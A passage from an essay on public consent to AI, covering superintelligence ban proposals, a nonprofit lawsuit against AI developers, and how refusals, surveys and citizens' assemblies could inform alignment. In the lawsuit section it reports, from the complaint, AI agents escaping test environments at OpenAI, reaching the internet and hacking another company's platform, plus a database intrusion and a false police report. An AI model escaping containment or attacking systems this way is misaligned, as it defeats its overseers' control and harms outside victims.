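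Withdrawing a system can also impose a change on people without their consent. The #Keep4o users depended on a model that OpenAI removed, and they would have had the same grounds for complaint if critics of AI had forced the removal. Anyone who argues that deployment needs the consent of those affected has to explain why withdrawal doesn't need it too.

Some impositions are easier to correct than others. A temporary pause leaves more options open than a permanent ban or a deployment that nobody can undo, so it may be fair while the people affected decide. Pauses have drawbacks, however, and the case for one is weaker when people already rely on the system. If the problem is that nobody asked the people affected, a proper vote could fix it without changing the system, but a vote could not fix a violation of someone's rights.

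Marcus accepts that AI companies lack public consent but rejects a permanent ban as the answer. In September 2026 he both called for a boycott of generative AI and opposed the most sweeping restriction on AI before Congress (Marcus, 2026, *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*).

### Refusing superintelligence

The consent argument applies most clearly to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. Several leading companies say they intend to build it. If it worked as they hope, it would change the lives even of people who had never used a chatbot. If it went badly wrong, it could cause human extinction, a risk no individual can opt out of. Critics have therefore asked the public, Congress and the courts to refuse it for everyone.

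On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued five AI developers. The table compares what each would stop and what would allow work to resume, and includes a narrower request from Florida.

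| Proposal | What it would halt | What would end the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety, and strong public buy-in |
| The act's ban | Development and deployment of superintelligence | Another act of Congress |
| The act's pause | Development of advanced AI | Safety rules from a new federal agency |
| The nonprofits' lawsuit | New models from five developers | A later decision by the courts |
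| Florida's request | New models from OpenAI | Outside oversight |

### The statement's demand for public buy-in

The statement proposes a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until it has "strong public buy-in". The second condition requires public consent. At present, companies may build superintelligence unless a government stops them, so society has to opt out. Under the proposal, people who want superintelligence would first have to persuade the public to opt in. This may be the most important change the statement proposes, because the existing arrangement continues if nobody acts.

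More than 50,000 people had signed the statement when the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, which calls them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. According to the Future of Life Institute, they included one president's national security adviser, another's chief strategist, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Support from opposing parties and from inside the industry makes it hard to dismiss the statement as one faction's view. But the signatories were self-selected, and they are a tiny share of the people a superintelligence would affect.

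The institute's polling is more relevant. A commenter on plex (2025), *Statement on Superintelligence*, reported that 64% felt superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proved safe, or held much the same view, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The institute was campaigning for a prohibition, so it had an interest in the result. The question was also about proof of safety, so it is better evidence for the statement's first condition than for its second. Someone who wants proof of safety may be willing to leave the decision to scientists once they have that proof.

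The statement does not define "strong" or specify who would measure it and which public has to agree. A majority of Americans could not consent for people in India or Brazil. In *The perpetual technological cage*, a signatory takes the demand furthest, arguing that unless superintelligence comes with a global consensus, everyone will share the risks but not the benefits. A literal global consensus would bring back the universal veto. A more workable test might combine approval by national legislatures with an international agreement, though billions of people live under governments they cannot vote out.

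The public would still have reason to want a separate say even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe. A perfectly controllable superintelligence could put most people out of work or give whoever controlled it enormous power, and scientists have no special authority to decide whether that would be acceptable.

### The bill in Congress

A bill seems a better way to obtain public consent than a petition, because voters elected the people who decide on it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had clear rules and a way to review models, and commit the United States to seeking similar bans abroad. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty.

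The bill's wording is a problem even for people who share its aim. It defines superintelligence to include systems that match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which could describe models already in use. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) points out that the bill also bans any system with one of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said today's models could already automate research to build smarter AI, so by their own description the bill would outlaw current systems. The ban covers building, possessing and funding such systems, and the criminal penalties extend to reckless violations.

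Reason also objects that the bill would punish companies for what their systems could do, not for harm they have done. Laws on explosives do the same, and few people would want those laws to apply only after an explosion. The objection is stronger where it concerns people who want the technology. They may have consented to today's models by choosing and paying for them, and a ban aimed at a future danger would take those models away too. ITIF's *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation* (2026), a statement from a technology policy think tank, adds that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower families' costs. The people who would gain most from a new treatment probably don't attend either side's rallies.

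Marcus thinks a temporary pause of even several years may be justified, but that a permanent ban by the United States alone would leave it behind. He prefers a proposal by Anthony Aguirre, under which developers could build more powerful general systems only after demonstrating to a capable independent authority that they had sufficient alignment, control and oversight. That would give companies a reason to work on safety, whereas under the bill only Congress could lift the ban. But Aguirre's proposal is a weaker response to missing consent than the statement his own institute published, because it replaces public buy-in with the judgement of an expert body. The bill leaves the decision to Congress, which voters can influence.

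The Associated Press reported in *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a member of OpenAI's safety staff. It also reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won control in November, but any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in January must be reintroduced. Casar now talks about a "skinny bill" against AI that designs and builds better AI, and he thinks some Republicans might support it. Most bills die without a vote, so if the original bill does too, that won't show that the public has approved superintelligence.

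### The lawsuit

In their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the nonprofits Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI ask a court to act without waiting for Congress. The complaint opens with an incident in July, when hundreds of AI agents escaped their test environments at OpenAI, reached the internet and hacked another company's platform. OpenAI did not find out for days. The complaint also lists an intrusion into an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. These incidents support the first step of the consent argument better than any forecast, because the victims did not have to use the models to be harmed.

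The plaintiffs also cite the developers' own words, such as the estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI's future has about a 25% chance of going "really, really badly." They accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, a legal term for harm to the public's health or enjoyment, and say that California's law against unfair business practices allows a judge to stop it, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). People who never agreed to anything can use nuisance law. For example, a family that lives beside a foul-smelling factory can sue without having bought its products.

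But the plaintiffs must prove unlawful harm, not just missing consent. Under California's unfair competition law, private plaintiffs must also have lost money or property themselves. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a doctors' association suing the insurer Aetna. Diverted resources are still an odd basis for a case about the survival of humanity, and the plaintiffs' reliance on them shows how hard the law makes it to sue over missing consent alone.

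There is also a democratic objection. If the nonprofits win, a judge in San Francisco will have halted a technology used around the world at the request of four unelected organisations. The nonprofits can answer that judges enforce laws that voters or their representatives made, and that the companies' executives are unelected too. This is a fair answer if the court finds that the companies broke the law. It is less convincing if the judge has to settle the political question of how much risk society should accept in return for medical research and cheaper services.

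A court could avoid some of that difficulty by choosing a smaller remedy. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The following month, eight other states sued OpenAI, seeking an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure the models are aligned with human values. After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards. It made that decision before the judge had ruled, and it did not say the public would have any part in deciding when training could resume.

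## Refusal as evidence for aligning AI systems

When AI developers ask people what they want, they usually ask how a model should answer rather than whether to build it. The replies matter for alignment, the work of making an AI system act on the values or intentions it is meant to serve, because someone has to decide whose values those are. People who refuse a system seldom appear in the evidence its developer collects.

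Much of that evidence consists of ratings. People compare two answers to the same question, and the developer trains the model to produce more answers like the ones they prefer. Raters also help to test finished models. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a study by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, American contractors earning at least $15.50 an hour talked to two models at once and picked the better response at each turn. A rater who can only pick between two responses cannot say that neither model should exist.

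Developers also study usage data, such as which features people open and when they cancel. They write principles for their models in a document that Anthropic calls a constitution and OpenAI calls the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company has revised its document as it learned about users' needs and heard from the public. Developers occasionally hold public consultations in which a sample of people propose or judge such principles.

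Ratings come only from people who agreed to do the rating, and usage data come only from people who use the product. A consultation can also reach people who have never used a chatbot, but only if the developer invites them.

The philosopher Iason Gabriel asked in 2020 how to choose principles for AI when people disagree about morality. As Huang and colleagues summarise his answer, the task is to find principles that people widely consider fair, rather than to find "the true moral theory and then program it in machines". People who disagree about the principles may still accept the outcome of a fair procedure, one that gives no side an arbitrary advantage. Listening only to users gives them an advantage, though not always an arbitrary one. They are the right people to judge whether a chatbot's recipe is easy to follow, but they have no special authority over whether it should edit photographs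 of strangers.

### The people missing from user feedback

A simple formula shows how far user feedback can differ from public opinion:

*population approval = share of users × users' approval + share of non-users × non-users' approval*

Suppose half the population uses a chatbot, and 80% of users approve of it but only 20% of non-users do:

*0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%*

User feedback shows 80% approval, which is 30 points too high, and more ratings from users would not reduce the error. Without data on non-users, the developer could conclude only that between 40% and 90% of the population approved. A random survey of 1,000 non-users would measure their approval to within about 2.5 points, so the error would be cheap to correct.

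Refusal can make user feedback look better. If 40 of a chatbot's 50 users approve of it, its approval rate is 80%. If five of the ten who disapprove then cancel, the rate rises to 89% (40 of 45), although nobody has changed their mind. A developer that tracks only this rate might think users liked its latest model more.

There is evidence of a real gap between users and non-users, though the 60-point figure is invented. Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, asked 197 people about ten possible uses of AI, with each person judging five. Support for developing these systems was about seven percentage points higher for each step up a scale of how often people used generative AI. Using AI may make people more favourable, or people who are already favourable may use it more. Either way, a sample of frequent users will overstate support.

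Participants also answered separately whether a system should exist and whether they would use it. About 63% thought somebody should develop an AI telemarketer, but 46% would use one. For an AI primary-school teacher, 38% supported development and 43% said they would use one if it existed. At least a few people would therefore use a teacher that they thought nobody should build, and anyone who judged satisfaction by counting users would miss their objection.

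### Using chatbots while distrusting their makers

National figures also show people both using AI and objecting to it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the Pew Research Center survey that Mozilla's chief executive cited, in which 59% of American adults lacked confidence in AI companies. Pew surveyed 5,119 people in the week ending 23 February, days before OpenAI's Pentagon deal. Of these, 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, when Pew worded the question slightly differently.

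Even if every non-user were among the 59% of adults who lack confidence in the companies, users would have to make up the remaining 8 percentage points, so at least one chatbot user in six lacks confidence in them. The true share is probably much higher, because some non-users must trust the companies. By the same reasoning, the 63% of adults who thought AI was advancing too quickly must include at least a quarter of users.

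Adults under 30 were the most likely to use chatbots (66%) and the most likely to expect AI to harm society (48%). A quarter of chatbot users said they enjoyed them "not too much" or "not at all". Some may feel they have little choice but to use them. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* describes a 20-year-old student who felt she had to learn to use AI to compete for jobs, even if it conflicted with her ethics.

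Pew asked people who did not use chatbots how far each of five reasons explained it:

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Minor reason | Not a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 23% | 16% |
| Concern about use of personal information | 54% | 24% | 20% |
| Don't trust them to be accurate | 45% | 30% | 23% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% | 44% |
| Others would judge them | 3% | 11% | 85% |

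Many non-users are not refusing chatbots. Some don't know how to use one and might be willing to learn, and 16% said they were somewhat likely to use one within a year. Others have firmly decided against it, since 40% said they were not at all likely to. Non-users also tended to be older and poorer. Only 23% of people aged 65 or over used chatbots, and 41% of people on lower incomes did, compared with 66% on upper incomes. User feedback underrepresents these groups whatever their reasons for not using chatbots.

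None of the five options covers what AI is for, who owns it or whether people had a choice, so the survey can reach people who refuse AI and still miss their reasons. An illustrator who avoids chatbots because their developers trained them on her work could tick "not interested", but Pew would learn very little about her objection.

### Rules for a model that already exists

OpenAI's first large attempt to consult the public began in May 2023, when *Democratic inputs to AI* (OpenAI, 2023) offered ten $100,000 grants for experiments in a democratic process to decide "what rules AI systems should follow", within the limits of the law. *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that nearly 1,000 teams applied.

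The ten winners found that public opinion could change from one day to the next, and that reaching people across digital and cultural divides was hard enough to skew the results, according to VentureBeat's *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR?* One team, Collective Dialogues, found 85% support for a clause requiring regular updates to any AI policy as people's understanding and the technology developed, Rappler reports. Taking part also made people more inclined to think the public could help guide AI.

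Participants could help decide the rules for how an AI system should behave, but the programme's question did not cover whether OpenAI should build or deploy the system.

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project trained a model on principles from the public. Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family, because trials without this screening had produced unreliable data. Well-informed opponents of AI could pass the screening, but the people who knew least about AI had no say in rules that might later affect them.

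Participants voted on short statements through Polis, an online platform, and could add statements of their own. They cast 38,252 votes. Moderators reduced the list to 275 statements, and the researchers then sorted voters into two groups according to how they had voted. They ranked each statement by its "group-aware consensus":

*consensus = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree*

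The researchers wanted the public constitution to contain as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's own, which had 95, so they set the cut-off at 0.723. A statement needed roughly 85% support in both groups to qualify. One with 95% support in group A and 70% in group B would have scored 0.665 and failed.

Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two documents shared about half their ideas, but the public emphasized impartiality and making answers accessible to disabled people more. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution. Still, the results suggest that a developer can let the public write a model's principles without making the model less capable.

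The consensus formula gives a minority some protection against principles that only the majority likes, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) still describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The formula doesn't help people who want no model at all. If a group rejects a principle, the developer drops it but can go ahead with the rest.

Participants could have typed "do not build this", but the moderators would probably have removed it, because no model can follow an instruction not to exist. They similarly removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a constitution could not give the model that ability. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not seek public input on organisational or governance decisions, and warn that their method could distract from those decisions.

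OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a consultation with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English. OpenAI chose questions on which people might reasonably disagree. Participants ranked four possible answers to each question, explained their rankings, and could write criteria for judging the answers. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

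An 80% match between rankings measures how closely they agree on the order of answers, not how many people approve of OpenAI's models. Someone can rank four answers carefully and still think the company should not have released the model that wrote them. Participants could have said so in their explanations, but OpenAI was looking for changes to the Model Spec, and its internal reviewers decided which ones to adopt. The company did not check the final proposals with participants, and it acknowledges that its heavy use of automation may weaken the legitimacy of the process.

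In a later study based on the same questions, OpenAI asked people to score criteria for good answers from "avoid this" to "do this". Participants could add their own criteria, but nobody else saw them. If several people had written that the model should not answer such questions at all, none could have learned that others agreed.

### Asking about a future without the system

*Particip-AI* (Mun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) asked 295 Americans whether somebody should develop a particular use of AI, and they could answer no. The survey covered a technology much like current generative AI and a more powerful version five to ten years away. Each person thought of possible uses and picked the one they expected AI to change most. Before saying whether it should be developed, they described the benefits of developing it and the harms that might follow from misuse or failure. They then described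 the harms and benefits if nobody ever developed it or a government banned it.

Most participants (83%) said that somebody should develop their chosen use, and 17% said that nobody should. Asked what harm would come from not developing it, participants mentioned wasted time, inefficiency, slower innovation and the loss of help with a task, while 17% could think of no harm. Asked about the benefits of not developing it, 26% mentioned less dependence on technology, 21% learning skills and 18% job security.

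These answers predicted the final verdict better than people's views about developing the system did. In the table, a larger number means a stronger link, and a minus sign means higher ratings went with "should not".

| What participants rated | Link with the verdict |
|---|---|
| Harms of not developing it | 0.27 |
| Benefits of not developing it | −0.20 |
| Benefits of developing it | 0.16 |
| Harms from poor performance | −0.12 (not statistically significant) |
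| Harms from misuse | −0.08 (not statistically significant) |

Asking people only about a system's benefits and risks may miss much of what decides their opinion of it. Two participants thought much the same would be lost if nobody developed AI to help people buy groceries. One supported developing it anyway, while the other opposed it because without it people would have to "go outside and interact in society". Rating the shopping list or testing its accuracy would not have revealed this objection.

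The order of the questions could explain part of the result, since people considered life without the system just before giving their verdict. They may also have adjusted their answers to fit their general opinion of AI. Among those who opposed their chosen use, 55% also thought the current technology should not exist, compared with 14% of all participants. The other 45% of opponents accepted the technology but not this use of it.

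The 83% reflects judgments about uses that participants had thought of themselves, often in medicine, education or research, so it is not an approval rating for the AI that companies sell. Participants took the survey on a paid online platform, which people uncomfortable with technology are unlikely to join, and no developer had promised to act on the answers. But the survey shows that ordinary people can compare having a system with not having it in about 25 minutes, so a developer can't easily claim that the question is too hard to ask.

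### What a refusal adds to a rating

Refusals can show that people object to what a system is asked to do, whereas ratings measure only how well it did it. A police officer might rate a licence-plate search highly for its speed, while drivers in Evanston object that their city's cameras were helping federal border agents. Improving the search would not address the drivers' objection to its purpose.

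Refusal can also reveal objections to ownership. Someone may like a poster they made with an image generator but still think the developer should have paid the illustrators whose drawings it used for training. People may also like a product but object to how a company imposed it, as many #Keep4o users did when OpenAI replaced a model they relied on.

Developers can meet some objections, but not all, by changing a model's behaviour. If illustrators complain that an image generator copies their styles, its developer can train it to decline requests for a living artist's style. If they object that it was trained on their drawings without permission, the developer needs licences, and perhaps a new model. If they think such generators should not compete with illustrators at all, only withdrawing the generator would satisfy them.

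In a 2025 survey, Mun and colleagues asked people what would change their minds about each use of AI. In the answers, 53% mentioned how well the system worked and 42% mentioned effects on society, such as lost jobs. (An answer could mention both.) When people thought that nobody should develop the system, effects on society were the most common concern. One participant wrote that in primary teaching "a human touch is 100% necessary", an objection that better test scores for the AI teacher would not remove.

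On its own, though, a refusal is poor evidence of why somebody refused, and a developer can learn more by asking. An optional question on ChatGPT's cancellation page would help OpenAI separate people who objected to the Pentagon contract from those who wanted to save $20, and OpenAI could use follow-up interviews to find out what would bring them back.

The strength of an objection is also hard to judge. An artist who gives up a well-paid job rather than use AI probably objects more strongly than someone who turns off a browser feature. But giving up income is a fair measure of conviction only between people who can equally afford to lose it. A colleague with two children and no savings may object just as strongly and keep the job. If developers gave the most weight to refusals that involved the largest sacrifices, they would tend to hear from people with money to spare, along with a few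 who were willing to suffer for their beliefs.

A refusal also does not show how many other people agree, though it can give a developer a reason to survey a representative sample. Even a rare objection can matter if it concerns a serious harm to a few people, such as losing their home care.

Treating the number of refusals as a score to reduce would be a mistake, because a developer could lower it just as effectively by hiding the off switch as by answering the objection. Chappidi and Singh distinguish feedback an organisation asks for from resistance outsiders impose on it. A developer chooses the questions, participants and timing of its own consultations, so it may learn things from outside objections that it would never have thought to ask about.

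### Polls, assemblies and protest

Polls such as Gallup's on data centres count opponents better than protests do, but the pollster chooses the questions, and people have to agree to take part. In Pew's February survey, 87% of the panel members who received it responded, but the overall response rate was 3%, counting everyone who had declined to join the panel or later dropped out. Pew can adjust for having too few young or low-income people. It is harder to adjust for having too few people who distrust institutions and ignore surveys, and if they also tend to dislike AI, the poll would undercount opponents. Consultations by AI companies probably have a worse version of this problem, because someone who thinks that OpenAI should stop building models has little reason to help it by ranking their answers.

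A citizens' assembly is meant to show what people would think if they had time to study a question. Organisers invite people at random and choose a group that resembles the population. Its members hear from experts and campaigners, discuss the evidence over several days or weekends, and vote on recommendations. Huang and colleagues contrast this with methods that add up individual preferences. Their own participants voted on one another's statements without discussing them, and the researchers suggest that discussion could have produced a more considered result.

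Supporters of deliberation argue that an assembly should carry more weight than a protest. Protesters choose themselves, and often have more free time or stronger feelings than other people. They don't have to consider those who would benefit from the system, or say what they would give up to stop it. They can also be wrong about the facts, as many opponents of GM food were about its safety. An assembly on AI in hospitals would have to listen to patients waiting for a diagnosis as well as nurses worried about their jobs.

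I think this is a good argument for letting an assembly settle a dispute, but a weaker one for ignoring the protest that started it. Whoever organises an assembly usually sets its question, and an AI company could convene one on how its chatbot should discuss abortion without ever asking whether schools should use the chatbot. The assembly may also have no power. In 2019 and 2020, 150 randomly chosen French citizens drew up 149 proposals on climate change. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but he immediately rejected three, and the government and parliament weakened many of the others.

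Deliberation without the power to stop a project may therefore change only how the project looks. It could even help the owner, who can tell critics that the public has had its say. Protesters have no formal power either, but they can make a company lose customers, staff or time. That threat may persuade the company to hold an assembly and take its advice.

Ireland tied public deliberation more clearly to a decision. In 2017 a citizens' assembly of 99 members and a chair recommended ending the country's near-total constitutional ban on abortion. A parliamentary committee studied the recommendations, and the government held a referendum in 2018, in which 66% voted to repeal the ban. Campaigners had spent decades protesting to get the question onto the agenda, and the assembly then deliberated on how to answer it. An AI developer could copy part of this arrangement by stating in advance which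 deployment it would cancel if an assembly voted against it. None of the consultations by OpenAI and Anthropic included such a promise.

The public can refuse a technology even after it has been built. In November 1978, 50.5% of Austrian voters opposed opening a completed nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and it never opened. The chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, had suggested that he might resign if he lost, so some people may have voted against him rather than the reactor. Unlike AI consultations, the vote had the power to stop a deployment, but it still left some doubt about what people were refusing.
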